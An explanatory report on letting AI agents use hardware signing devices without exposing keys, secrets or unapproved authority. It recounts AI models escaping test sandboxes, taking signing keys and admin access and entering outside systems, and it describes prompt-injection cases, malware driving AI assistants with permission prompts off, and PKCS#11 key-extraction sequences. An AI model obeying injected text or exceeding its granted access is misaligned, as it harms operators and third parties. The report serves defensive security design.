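# Hardware Interfaces for AI Agents: Lending a Device's Powers Without Handing Over Its Keys, Secrets or Authority

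## What a device boundary protects when the caller is an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. It edits files, runs commands, sends messages and calls online services on behalf of a person or organisation, called the operator. Some of that work needs hardware, such as a security key that logs someone in, a payment chip, an electronic lock, or a device that signs software so that customers can check it came from the maker. A hardware interface for agents is the set of commands, checks and approval steps that lets such a device do a job for an agent without handing over control of everything else the device guards.

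Every such interface depends on a trust boundary, where the device accepts only requests of a defined form and checks any claims that come with them. Engineers built these boundaries long before language models existed, mainly to keep out thieves and malicious software. An agent is neither, since the operator chose it, installed it and connected it to the device, but its next request may still originate in text that a stranger wrote.

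Suppose an agent on a developer's laptop has to publish a new version of a program. It needs a signature on one file, the release file, and the signing key is stored in a hardware device attached to the laptop.

### Keys, signatures and secure hardware

A digital signature lets anyone check that a file came from a particular issuer and has not changed since. The issuer starts by generating a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers: a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which the issuer hands out freely. Signing begins with a hash, a short fingerprint of the file. The widely used hash function SHA-256 reduces a file of any length to 256 bits. Altering one character of the file gives a completely different result, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. With *m* for the file, *H* for the hash function and *sk* for the private key, the signature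 is

*s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*m*))

Anyone who has the file, the signature and the public key *pk* can then compute Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), *s*), which succeeds only if the file is unchanged and the signature came from the matching private key. In the release example, the update program on each customer's computer is the relying party, meaning whoever checks the signature and acts on it. The program installs the file if the check succeeds.

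A valid signature proves only that the private key was used to compute it. It doesn't record who requested the signature, why, or whether a person looked at the file first.

Anyone who copies the bits of a private key (the raw key) can sign on any machine, and no relying party can tell those signatures from the owner's. Secure hardware is designed to prevent this copying, and it comes in four main kinds. A secure element is a small tamper-resistant chip, like those in bank cards and phones. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a component of most recent personal computers that holds keys and records which software the machine started with. A hardware security module (HSM) is a larger appliance or plug-in card that serves many callers, typically in a bank or a company that issues certificates. A processor enclave is a protected area inside a general-purpose processor where code can use secrets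 that even the operating system cannot read.

*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, Huawei, 2026) explains that key-holding devices all keep the private key inside and give the computer outside only the result of an operation. Software refers to the key through a handle, a reference number that contains no part of the key. These devices differ in what else they protect. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026), a design proposal that has not been fully implemented, ranks a TPM below an enclave environment because a TPM protects only the key, while an enclave can also isolate the agent's code.

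### How an agent reaches the device

Agents commonly use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a messaging standard that Anthropic, maker of the Claude models, released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* extends the same kind of access to microscopes and robotic arms. To let an agent request a signature on the release file, the operator would install an MCP server, a small program between the agent and the signing device that offers a tool named, say, sign_release.

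The agent's client software requests a list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, plain-language description and arguments. The model receives that list as text. When the model's output contains a request for sign_release with the hash of a file, the client sends the request to the server as a structured message. The server passes it to the device, and the signature comes back as part of the model's input text. In the July 2026 version of the standard, each message is self-contained and carries its own protocol version and client name, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's announcement.

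Nothing in this sequence requires anyone to approve the call. The Model Context Protocol (2026) specification describes tools as "model-controlled" and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call, but lets application developers decide how. The US National Security Agency's guidance from May 2026, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, adds that authorisation in the protocol is optional and that many deployments omit authentication. A device that signs whatever arrives over MCP may therefore sign something the operator never agreed to.

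The main concern is prompt injection, in which text the agent reads steers it as if the operator had written it. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, gives a simple case. A user asks a coding assistant to find a popular project and set it up. An attacker has added a line to the project's README, its introductory document, addressed "To the AI" and telling it to download and run a program. The assistant reads the README as part of the job, the line enters the same stream of text as the user's request, and the model may issue the command. Dehghantanha judges that filters and clearer separation between instructions and data help but are not yet reliable. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), produced by six government agencies, also treats prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from their language models. In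 the release example, the injected line might name a different file to sign.

### Three things to withhold

A device that serves an agent must withhold three things from it: the raw key, any global secret, and what might be called silent authority. A global secret opens many services, accounts or devices at once, such as an account-wide access token or the master seed from which a hardware wallet derives all its keys. Silent authority is the power to make the device act without the operator having approved the action or being able to notice it. A device can give away any one of these while still protecting the other two.

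If the operator keeps a separate signing key for this one program in a file on the laptop, a signing tool that waits for a click before each signature does not protect the key itself. An agent hijacked by prompt injection can read the file and send its contents to an attacker without any click, and the attacker can then sign malicious releases on another computer at any time. Sambrook and Sovio recount that an agent framework called OpenClaw lost private keys in under five minutes because of instructions in a single email. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in the company's internal tests obtained the signing key of Artifactory, a service that stores software packages, in July 2026 and used it to forge administrator credentials.

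A global secret can leak even when the signing key stays in the device and the operator approves every signature there. The agent still has to upload the signed file, so the operator leaves it a GitHub token that covers the whole account. This is a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it, and it opens every private project as well as the one with the release. Ganesan's table of incidents includes a similar case from 2025, which involved no signing key. A malicious issue, or problem report, in a public GitHub repository led an agent to read the user's private repositories and publish their contents, because one token covered them all. Separate keys for separate services would have narrowed the loss.

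Silent authority remains after both repairs. The key is now in hardware and signs only for this program, and the upload token reaches only one repository. The agent can still read the poisoned README and submit the hash of a tampered file. The device then signs the hash and customers' computers install the file, even though no secret has leaked. Sambrook and Sovio point out that any request succeeds once it arrives through a valid session, so hardware moves the attack from "read the key" to "convince the agent to invoke the key." Security researchers call this pattern the confused deputy, a component that uses its real authority for someone who lacks it.

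The definition of silent authority includes both approval and notice because an operator may sensibly let a device sign routine test builds without a prompt each time. The operator then needs a limit on what the device will sign without asking, and a record of what it signed.

### Why the agent counts as untrusted

The threat model behind these designs, which states who might attack and with what powers, places the agent outside the trust boundary, even though most agents do most jobs correctly. Injected text may influence an agent, or the agent may make a mistake, such as submitting the hash of last week's unfinished build. It may also act outside its instructions with no attacker involved. In July 2026, OpenAI's own models broke out of isolated security tests and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents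 in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Both companies ran these tests with fewer safeguards than their public products have, and Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, so the incidents don't show how often such behaviour occurs in everyday use. The designer of a signing device still has to account for it because it can occur.

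Besides the agent itself, Ganesan lists as threats an attacker who controls text the agent reads, malicious code running on the same computer with the user's privileges, an attacker who runs servers the agent might contact, and one who has altered the software image of a cloud machine where the agent runs. The other exclusions are conventional. Ganesan leaves out attackers with administrator powers on the developer's computer, physical attacks on the hardware, and a person who knowingly approves something harmful. Sambrook and Sovio also exclude physical attacks, along with a compromised operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the machine.

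Excluding administrator powers now looks harder to justify. OpenAI reports that its agents gained full administrator access on one of the company's own research clusters. If an agent can do that to its host, it can defeat every safeguard running there, and only the protections enforced by the device itself remain.

Ganesan names three differences between AI agents and the malicious or buggy programs that have always existed. The most basic is that an agent reads untrusted text as part of its work. A conventional release script signs the file its author told it to sign, and text in a README cannot change that. The identity of the calling program is therefore a good guide to what it will request. It is a much weaker guide with an agent, because the same agent's requests vary with whatever it has just read.

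An agent also starts other processes. To test the release, it may run a build script, which runs an installer, which runs code from a package that nobody at the company has inspected. The agent's safeguards do not monitor these processes, which usually inherit the permissions of the user's account. This is ambient authority, permission that a program has because of where it runs, regardless of what it is doing. If the signing device accepts any request from that account, code in the uninspected package can send one too.

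Finally, an agent can request signatures faster than a person can review them. A developer who signs one release a week will probably notice a second request. But if a device takes a tenth of a second per signature, an agent could obtain 36,000 in an hour, and a person who reviews the log that evening would learn of them too late to stop them.

### How many credentials already lie exposed

An attack on Nx in August 2025 shows what secrets ordinary developer machines hold. Nx is a build tool that developers download millions of times a week from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. SecurityWeek's *Over 6,700 Private Repositories Made Public in Nx Supply Chain Attack* reports that an attacker used an Nx publishing token to release eight malicious versions. When installed, these versions ran a script that searched the computer for GitHub and npm tokens, private keys for remote login,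 service passwords and cryptocurrency wallets, and uploaded what it found to public GitHub repositories.

The standard figures for the damage, 2,349 credentials from 1,079 machines, come from GitGuardian's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack* (2025). GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked secrets, counted 1,079 repositories with at least one secret in them and treated each as one compromised system. About half of the credentials still worked when the company checked. A day later, the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make private repositories public. GitGuardian counted 10,767 of these, while SecurityWeek cites a count of just over 6,700 from the security firm Wiz. On either count, global secrets stolen from about a thousand machines exposed several times as many private repositories. By GitGuardian's count, the newly public repositories contained another 82,901 secrets, of which 11,168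 were valid.

According to Wiz's *s1ngularity*, the malware also started the victims' own AI command-line assistants with their permission prompts switched off and told them to search the disk. GitGuardian found that 95 of 366 targeted systems produced the file the malware requested, and inferred that many of the assistants had refused. Wiz, however, reported hundreds of successes. Refusals by a model evidently stopped some of the searches, but they are an unreliable way to protect a key.

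Developers publish many secrets by accident. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28.65 million new secrets in code made public on GitHub during 2025, 34% more than the year before. The company found 24,008 distinct secrets in MCP configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Popular setup guides are partly to blame, since many recommend writing the credential straight into the file. These are a vendor's own counts, and the number found includes secrets that have long since expired. The number confirmed to work may be too low, because GitGuardian says that about 46% of critical secrets can't be validated automatically. When the company retested credentials that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

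Google API keys were the most common working secrets GitGuardian found in MCP files, at 19.2%, followed by database connection strings at 14%. The client has to send both to the service as text, so storing them in a chip achieves little if the chip must return them at every login. The release-signing key can stay in the chip, because the chip can use it to sign without revealing it.

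## Keys that software can use but cannot read

A private key is non-exportable if no sequence of commands, from any caller, makes the device reveal the key's bits or enough information to rebuild them. The definition has to cover sequences because a device that refuses every direct request to read a key can still reveal it through two or three permitted commands in a row. Researchers have extracted keys from commercial devices this way.

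Much of the evidence comes from PKCS#11, a widely used programming interface for hardware that holds keys. RSA Security developed it in the 1990s, and the standards body OASIS now maintains it. In May, OASIS (2026) was preparing to announce version 3.2 as a full standard.

### A signing call, step by step

In the release example, the MCP server that offers sign_release would load a PKCS#11 library supplied by the device's manufacturer. OASIS's *PKCS #11 Cryptographic Token Interface Usage Guide Version 3.2* (2025) explains how a program then works with such a device. The server opens a session, a logical connection to the device, and receives a number that identifies the session. It logs in, usually with a PIN. It then searches the device for an object with certain properties, such as a private key labelled "release", and receives the key's handle, a number such as 7.

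To sign, the server makes two more calls. The first starts the operation and passes the session, the signing algorithm and the key handle, as Thales' *Signing and MACing functions* describes for that company's devices. The second sends the data, here the hash of the release file. The device returns the signature, which is 64 bytes long with a common elliptic-curve algorithm.

A handle, the number a program uses to refer to an object, works only in that program. In an example from the OASIS guide, one program has the handle 7 for an object and a second program has the handle 1 for the same object, and neither can use the other's handle. An agent that copies a handle into a public log therefore leaks nothing that another program could use.

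The login matters much more. It applies to every session a program has open with the device, and OASIS notes that once it succeeds, the user "may perform any operation supported by the token" (the standard's name for the device). A build script running as a separate process has to log in for itself, but it can do so if it can read the PIN in a configuration file.

### The attributes that keep a key inside

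PKCS#11 stores a set of attributes with each key, many of them yes-or-no settings. A key marked sensitive cannot leave the device in readable form, and one marked unextractable cannot leave it even in encrypted form. Under version 3.1 of the OASIS specification, a program can turn either protection on but cannot turn it off.

If the only copy of the release key is in a device that breaks, the company can no longer sign updates that its customers' computers will accept. Many devices therefore allow encrypted export. A program can have the device wrap a key, which means encrypting it under another key inside the device, and then copy the ciphertext to a backup or a second device. A key that is sensitive but extractable can leave the device in this form.

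Other attributes record a key's past. One shows whether the key has always been sensitive, and another whether it has always been unextractable. A third, called "local", is true only if the device generated the key or copied it from a key it had generated.

An imported key has a weaker guarantee because its bits existed somewhere else before they reached the device. Marking it unextractable does not affect copies left in a backup or on the computer that created it. Sambrook and Sovio allow imports in their design but reserve the strongest guarantee for keys generated on the device. An operator who moves an old release key from a laptop file into hardware prevents future reads of that file, but anyone who had already copied the key can still sign with it. To block that person, the operator has to generate a new key in the device and get customers' update programs to accept its public key in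 place of the old one.

A program reads these attributes through the PKCS#11 library, and a compromised computer could return false ones. Some devices can provide an attestation, a signed statement about a key's origin that anyone relying on the key can check for themselves. According to Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate*, a blog post by a developer of such systems, the YubiKey security key can certify that it generated a key and will not export it.

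### Files, vaults and containers

Operators can keep a signing key in several other places, but all of them put the key in ordinary memory at some point. Any program with the user's permissions can read a key stored in a file at any time. A software vault, such as HashiCorp Vault, encrypts stored secrets and checks the caller's identity before releasing them. This protects the key on disk, but Sambrook and Sovio point out that in agent deployments the vault typically delivers the raw key into the tool server's memory when a call arrives, and a dump of that memory recovers it.

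A stricter arrangement injects the key at run time into a container, a restricted environment that the operating system isolates from other programs. The key is never written to disk, but it does enter the container's memory, where a sufficiently privileged process can read it.

| Where the operator keeps the key | When its bits are in readable memory or storage | What an attacker needs to copy it |
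|---|---|---|
| File or environment variable | All the time | The user's ordinary permissions |
| Software vault that releases the key | From each call until the server erases it | A dump of the server's memory |
| Container with run-time injection | While the container holds it | A privileged read of the container's memory |
| Hardware, imported key | Before and during import | A copy made before or during import |
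| Hardware, key generated on the device | Never, if the device works as designed | A flaw in the device or its commands |

Some vaults can also sign on their own server. This keeps the key out of the agent's container, but the key is still in the vault server's memory and could be stolen from there, though that server may be better guarded.

A PKCS#11 library can be written entirely in software, so using the standard does not prove that hardware is involved. Sambrook and Sovio developed their system with one such library, SoftHSMv2, before they tried it on a physical TPM. Switching required changing one line of configuration. A calling program sees the same handles and attributes in both cases, but the software library has the key in the computer's own memory when it signs.

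### Key storage in laptops and phones

Many operators already own suitable hardware, such as a TPM. A TPM usually keeps only a few keys permanently inside. It encrypts the others under a key that never leaves it and lets the computer store the ciphertext on disk, so someone who copies the disk can't use those keys without the same TPM. The Trusted Computing Group's *New spec implements PQC measures to mitigate quantum attacks* (2026) announced a version of the TPM specification that adds two algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers, one of them for signatures.

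Apple's Secure Enclave is a separate processor on the same chip as the main one. It generates its own keys and does not accept existing ones, so no earlier copies of them exist. Unmitigated Risk names two programs, Secretive and Paprika, that keep remote-login keys there. Even a user with full administrator powers on the Mac can't extract such a key, but can still request signatures with it, subject to any consent prompt.

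Most Android phones run key storage in a protected mode of the main processor. Since Android 9, some phones have offered StrongBox, which uses a separate secure processor with its own storage and random-number generator. StrongBox is slower and supports fewer algorithms, but a separate chip is much harder for attackers to reach than a protected mode on a shared one, as a flaw in Samsung phones later showed.

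### How permitted commands can reveal a key

*On the Security of PKCS #11* (Clulow, 2003) showed that a key's security depends on what the device allows other keys to do, as well as on the attributes an operator sets on the key itself, including its permanent markings.

His simplest attack uses a key *K* with two permissions, to wrap other keys and to decrypt data. The attacker wraps the target key under *K* and receives the ciphertext

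*T* = Encrypt(*K*, *target*)

The attacker then submits *T* to the decryption command as if it were an ordinary encrypted message:

Decrypt(*K*, *T*) = *target*

The device returns the target key in readable form. Each command is useful by itself and works as designed, but the device cannot detect that the "message" is one of its own keys.

An attacker can create a badly configured key if the device doesn't already hold one. Centenaro and Focardi's *Fixing PKCS#11 by key-diversification* presents the attack as three calls, the first of which generates a fresh key with both permissions. A read-only session is enough for this, because the standard lets such sessions create temporary keys. The attack also works on signing keys, because PKCS#11 lets a program wrap a private key under a symmetric one. In the release example, code from a poisoned package that has the device's PIN could take the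 signing key in three calls, provided the device supports these commands and the key is extractable.

Clulow notes that the wrap-then-decrypt attack works only on a key that can leave the device in encrypted form. Marking the release key unextractable therefore prevents the attack, but marking it only as sensitive does not.

Two of his other attacks reach keys that are both sensitive and unextractable. They rely on a command that derives a new key by flipping chosen bits of an existing one. Triple DES, a cipher common in banking at the time, applies three shorter keys, *k*₁, *k*₂ and *k*₃, one after another. The attacker derives a second triple key that differs from the target only by a known change Δ in *k*₁. The attacker encrypts a known text *P* under the original key and decrypts the result under the altered one. The steps that use *k*₂ and *k*₃ cancel out, leaving

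*P*′ = Decrypt(*k*₁ ⊕ Δ, Encrypt(*k*₁, *P*))

where ⊕ means flipping the bits of *k*₁ wherever Δ has a one. The attacker knows *P*, *P*′ and Δ, and can search for *k*₁ alone. That takes about 2⁵⁶ trials, roughly the effort needed to break single DES, which triple DES was supposed to replace. With 2¹⁶ pairs of altered keys the average falls to about 2⁴⁰. Clulow cites a machine built around a $1,000 circuit board that had completed a search of 2³⁹ in 22 hours, so the larger search would have taken about two days.

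Those figures are for old ciphers and do not apply to the algorithms that sign software today. But the attack still contradicts the standard's claim that rogue programs cannot compromise a sensitive key, even if they alter the commands sent to a device. OASIS repeated that claim in its April 2025 guide.

A device that forbids any key both to wrap and to decrypt can still leak keys, as *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens with Tookan* (Steel, 2011) shows. The attacker starts with handles to the target key *A* and another key *B*, both of them extractable. The attacker wraps *B* under *A*, then asks the device to unwrap the result. The device now contains two copies of *B*, each with its own handle and permissions. The attacker uses one copy to wrap *A*, then gives the other permission to decrypt and uses it to recover *A*, so no handle ever has both permissions.

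The trick works because a wrapped key in the standard format does not record what the key may be used for. Clulow had already identified this as a basic design flaw, since a program can import the same wrapped key twice and assign it a different role each time. He also found that the device would wrap a key under any public key the caller supplied. An attacker can therefore generate a key pair on another computer, submit the public half, and use the private half to decrypt the exported key without the device.

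### What the 2010 study found

These attacks might have remained theoretical if manufacturers had left out the dangerous commands. *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens* (Bortolozzo, Centenaro, Focardi and Steel, 2010) introduces a tool called Tookan to test whether they had. Tookan probes a device to learn which commands and settings it accepts, then builds a formal model of the device. It passes the model to a model checker, a program that searches systematically for a sequence of commands that reveals a protected key. If the model checker finds one, Tookan runs the sequence on the real device.

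The group tested 17 commercially available security tokens (USB devices and smart cards) and extracted keys from nine. The other eight withstood the attacks, but their functions were severely restricted. Steel later gave the number of vulnerable tokens as ten out of 18.

The project's results page on secgroup, the Venice researchers' site, lists the first attack that Tookan found on each device. On three of the ten vulnerable devices, that was a wrap-then-decrypt sequence. Six others returned the value of a sensitive key when the tool asked for it, although the standard requires an error, and one did the same with keys marked unextractable. These seven attacks needed no combination of operations, because the manufacturers had not enforced the basic rule.

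Every device that could wrap sensitive keys was vulnerable, and the devices that resisted the attacks did so because they lacked that function. Among the products tested, a customer in 2010 could therefore have encrypted backups of sensitive keys or protection from these attacks, but not both. The devices are old, so the results can't be used to estimate how many current ones leak.

The researchers notified manufacturers at least five months before publication. RSA, whose SecurID 800 was among the six devices that returned sensitive keys on request, registered the vulnerability publicly and issued a security advisory. Aladdin sent a two-page response. Steel describes the other manufacturers' reactions as minimal and says some mainly asked who else was affected.

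### Repairing the whole command set

secgroup also built *CryptokiX*, a repaired software token that lets a user switch on several protections separately, so that anyone could see which changes stop which attacks. One protection refuses conflicting permissions on the same key. Another makes permissions permanent, so that an attacker cannot give a key permission to wrap other keys, use it, and then replace that permission with permission to decrypt.

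A demonstration on secgroup shows that the ban on conflicting permissions does little by itself. The attack program submits the same random bytes twice for the device to unwrap as though they were a wrapped key. The device creates two copies of the same unknown key, one with permission to wrap and the other with permission to decrypt. The program wraps the secret key with the first copy and decrypts the result with the second. With only the ban switched on, CryptokiX blocks the simple three-call attack but not this one.

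One remedy is a wrapping format that binds a key's permissions to its ciphertext, so that the key has the same permissions when the device unwraps it. The other restricts a key's permissions according to how the key entered the device. The 2010 paper presents this as the first secure configuration to need no new cryptography. In Steel's summary, a newly generated key may either wrap and unwrap other keys, or encrypt and decrypt data. A key that arrives by unwrapping may only encrypt data and unwrap other keys. It can therefore never wrap or decrypt a secret, and both the two-copies attack and the random-bytes attack fail at the step that assigns the second role.

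Version 3.1 of the standard has attributes for building similar restrictions. An operator can require that a key be exported only under a wrapping key marked as trusted, and only the security officer, PKCS#11's administrator role, can mark it. Templates can limit which keys a wrapping key can wrap and how an unwrapped key can be used. But OASIS leaves much to the manufacturer, and by default a key can be wrapped under keys that aren't marked as trusted.

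Whether a key can be exported therefore depends on all the operations a device allows, so no flag on a single key can guarantee that it stays inside. The safest release key is generated on the device, marked sensitive and unextractable, and permitted only to sign. The operator should also disable key import, wrapping and derivation for any program the agent can reach, because an attacker may use those commands on keys the operator has forgotten about.

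### Attacks below the command set

A sound set of commands can still rely on faulty cryptography or on hardware that leaks. *Trust Dies in Darkness* (Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool, 2022) examined key storage in Samsung's Galaxy phones from the S8 to the S21. Samsung stored keys outside the processor's protected mode, encrypted with a cipher mode called AES-GCM. AES-GCM combines the data with a stream of bits that depends on the encryption key and a starting number that must never repeat.

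Samsung's software let the caller choose the number. An attacker could take the encrypted target key, note its starting number, and import a known key with the same one. Both ciphertexts then contain the same stream *s*:

*c*₁ = *target* ⊕ *s*  and  *c*₂ = *known* ⊕ *s*

The attacker computes *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ ⊕ *known*, which cancels the stream and leaves the target. On newer models, the researchers first had to make the phone use an older storage format that still had the weakness. The attack needed administrator-level control of Android, but no laboratory equipment or physical contact with the phone. Samsung issued patches in August and October 2021, before the paper appeared, so phones with those updates are no longer exposed to the attack.

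The EUCLEAK attack, which Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab published in September 2024, required physical possession of the security key. Roche found that one step of signing in a cryptographic library from the chipmaker Infineon took slightly more or less time depending on a secret number, and that the differences showed up in the chip's electromagnetic emissions. An attacker had to open the key, hold a probe near the chip for a few minutes while it signed, and then analyse the recordings. The equipment cost roughly €10,000. The weakness had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 high-level security certifications.

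YubiKey 5 devices with firmware older than version 5.7 were among those affected. Yubico, their manufacturer, rated the problem moderate and replaced Infineon's library with its own in version 5.7. Owners cannot update the firmware on a YubiKey, so every older device remains vulnerable to someone who can borrow and open it.

Processor enclaves have a different weak point, the connection to the computer's main memory. An enclave's code works on secrets held in that memory, and the processor encrypts data before sending it there. In the server processors that researchers attacked in 2025, the same data at the same address always produced the same ciphertext. TEE.fail, led by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recorded the traffic with a small circuit board placed between a memory module and its socket. It used the repeating patterns to recover secret keys from enclaves on current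 Intel and AMD servers, with equipment that cost under $1,000. Battering RAM, a related attack on an older type of memory, used a board costing about $50.

The TEE.fail attack required administrator control of the server and physical access to its hardware. Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves are not designed to resist physical attacks like this, and AMD said it planned no fix. An operator who rents a server therefore relies on the hosting company to keep attack hardware out of it.

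An agent hijacked by text in a README can't open a security key or install a circuit board, so the Samsung flaw is the most relevant of these to the release example. Exploiting it required only software with administrator powers, which OpenAI's agents obtained on one of the company's research clusters. EUCLEAK matters if someone steals or borrows the signing device, and the memory attacks matter if the operator moves the key to an enclave in somebody else's data centre. Unmitigated Risk advises keeping long-lived keys in hardware the user owns. Its author's own product, a certificate service, runs on Amazon's enclaves but keeps its signing keys in a separate hardware security module.

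## How an agent can misuse a key it cannot read

Suppose the release key is in a device that never exports it. An attacker who wants a signature on a tampered file can still get one without the key, for three reasons:

1. The device carries out any permitted request that arrives in a valid session.
2. The agent can send requests in such a session, because otherwise it couldn't get the release file signed.
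3. The agent reads text that other people wrote, and this text can change what it requests.

An attacker who can only write text, such as a line in a README, may therefore be able to get signatures from the device. How often this works depends on the model, but the hardware does not prevent it. A defender has to make at least one of the premises false. An agent that reads nothing from outside would be of little use, and no developer has shown that a model never follows injected text, so the defender has to control who holds the session and what happens to a request on its way to the device.

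### Hardy's compiler

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) gave this kind of attack its name. It describes an incident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers. Staff had given the compiler, a program that translates source code, permission to write to any file in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and Tymshare lost its billing information.

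According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own and the user's, and could not specify to the operating system which one it was using. The obvious fixes fail because a ban on output to the compiler's directory would block some legitimate requests, and a list of sensitive files would need updating whenever someone added a file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications needed more than two.

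Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and give permission to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not direct output there.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* applies Hardy's idea to AI agents. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), *R* is the set of permitted pairs of user and resource, and a confused deputy attack occurs when

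(*user*, *resource*) ∉ *R*  but  (*agent*, *resource*) ∈ *R*

An employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database might ask an agent that can open it to list everyone's salary. Software can prevent this by checking the employee's permissions instead of the agent's.

The same check would not help in the release example. The developer started the task and may sign any file, so a request to sign the tampered one passes. *Silent Egress* (2026) explains that in Hardy's case it is unclear whom the program is serving, while with an agent it is unclear what the person it serves intended. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) likewise defines the attack as an unintended use by an authorised agent. A device can check permissions against a list, but it has no record of what the person intended unless somebody supplies one.

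### Keys in ssh-agent

System administrators have faced a similar problem for decades. Many people log in to remote computers over SSH using a private key. A program called ssh-agent, which has nothing to do with AI agents, keeps such keys in memory and signs login requests for other programs, so the user doesn't have to type a passphrase each time.

Programs reach ssh-agent through a socket, a connection point with a path like a file's. OpenBSD's manual page, *SSH-AGENT(1)*, describes the socket as accessible only to the current user but "easily abused by root or another instance of the same user." An AI agent that runs commands on a developer's laptop usually runs them under the developer's account, so it can log in to the developer's servers through the socket without reading a key.

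The risk spreads to other machines when the user turns on forwarding, which lets programs on a remote server send signing requests back to ssh-agent on the laptop. OpenBSD's *ssh* manual warns that an attacker on the server cannot obtain the keys but can use them to log in as the user. This happened in 2019 to Matrix.org, which runs a server for the Matrix messaging network. According to the timeline in *We have discovered and addressed a security breach* (2019), an attacker took over a build server on 13 March. On 4 April the attacker hijacked a forwarded ssh-agent connection on a build machine and used it to enter the production systems. Matrix.org took its service offline a week later and rebuilt those systems.

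OpenSSH, the project that maintains these programs, has since reduced what a stolen connection can do. Until October 2025, ssh-agent put its socket in the shared folder for temporary files, which many restricted programs can reach. One change, in OpenSSH's *release 10.1* (2025), reduced this ambient authority by moving the socket to a folder in the user's home directory, so that a program confined to temporary files could not also use the keys.

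Another change restricts where a key can log in. OpenSSH (2022) released these destination limits in version 8.9. A user can load a key with the rule that it may log in only to server A, or to server B by way of A. Miller, in *SSH agent restriction*, explains how ssh-agent enforces the rule:

1. When a connection opens, the remote server signs the connection's unique identifier with the server's own key. The SSH program on the laptop passes this signature to ssh-agent, which checks it and records the server.
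2. A login request includes the key of the server that will receive it, and this is part of the data to be signed.
3. Before signing, ssh-agent reads the destination from the data and compares it with the user's rule.

An attacker who controls server A can still use the key wherever the rule allows its use through A. The attacker can also make the route look longer than it was, but can't fake the final destination, because the signature covers it.

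The method works because a login request has a fixed format and names its destination. Miller notes that restricted keys cannot sign files, because ssh-agent must find everything it needs for the comparison in the data itself. He suggests that a later version might allow a forwarded key to sign Git commits, but a commit would contain nothing that corresponds to the destination. The release file has the same problem, since its hash does not show whether the developer approved it.

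Even a sound rule can fail if the code that applies it has a bug. In August, OpenSSH's *release 10.5* (2026) fixed a flaw in the destination limits. While locked, ssh-agent had been rejecting the messages that identify forwarded connections, so remote programs could perform operations meant only for local use, including some with restricted keys.

### A gateway between agent and device

If the data to be signed doesn't show what the operator intended, the operator can record it somewhere else. Sambrook and Sovio built a system around such a record. At its centre is a gateway, an MCP server that they call the Agent Kernel, which receives the agent's requests and alone passes them to the device. The device still signs whatever arrives in a valid session, but the agent no longer has a session with it. The system has five layers:

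1. Registration. Before any work starts, the operator registers the agent and the key-holding service, with an identity key for each and a list of the tools the agent may use. An unregistered program cannot open a session with the gateway.
2. Session. Each conversation gets an encrypted token containing the agent's identity, its permitted tools, a limit on signatures, an expiry time and the exact words of the operator's request. The system records those words before the agent reads any outside text.
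3. Fixed rules. The gateway checks the tool, the signature limit and the hash of the file, and notes whether the agent has fetched outside content during the session.
4. Judgement. A second language model compares the operator's words with the proposed action, which it sees only as a tool name, key, file name, size and partial hash. It can block the request. The gateway asks a person if the judge is unsure, if the session contains outside content, or if the operator recorded no hash in advance.
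5. Hardware. A request that passes all of this goes to the device through PKCS#11, and the signature comes back.

The judge proved unreliable in tests, and the system's guarantee does not depend on it.

Sambrook and Sovio also attacked the session directly, without a language model. They reused an old handshake, altered the token, tried to replace the recorded request and asked for more signatures than the limit allowed. They ran each attack 20 times, and all 80 attempts failed.

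The gateway gives the agent tools to list keys, read files, fetch web pages, and request signatures on files, commits and emails. A separate trusted program, the runner, has the tools to record the operator's request, register a hash or approve a waiting signature. These do not appear in the agent's tool list. If the agent could register a hash, an attacker could get a tampered file signed by injecting text that instructs the agent to register the file before requesting the signature.

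Leaving a tool off the list isn't enough, because an agent that can run commands might write a script that calls it. The gateway therefore has to reject such calls from every program except the runner. The paper's main text reserves the tool that starts a session for the runner, but an appendix describes the agent calling it.

### Committing to the release file

A commitment is a record of the exact action that the operator approves, made before the agent reads anything untrusted. For the release file *m*, the developer computes

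*c* = *H*(*m*)

and the runner registers *c* with the gateway. The agent then starts work and reads the poisoned README, which leads it to request a signature on a different file, *m*′. The gateway computes *H*(*m*′) and passes the request on only if

*H*(*m*′) = *c*

The two hashes differ, so the gateway rejects the request in less than a millisecond. An attacker has no practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Renaming the tampered file does not help, nor does a more persuasive injection, because the comparison does not involve a language model. Even an attacker who controls everything the agent writes can obtain only the signature the developer already approved.

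Like Hardy's capability, the commitment attaches the permission to one particular object, whereas an ordinary signing session lets the agent sign anything.

The gateway keeps one hash per session, and each new commitment replaces the last. A list would be more convenient for a developer releasing several files, but if an entry were left unused, an attacker could inject text that makes the agent swap one approved file for another. For example, the agent might get an approved test build signed and publish it instead of the finished version.

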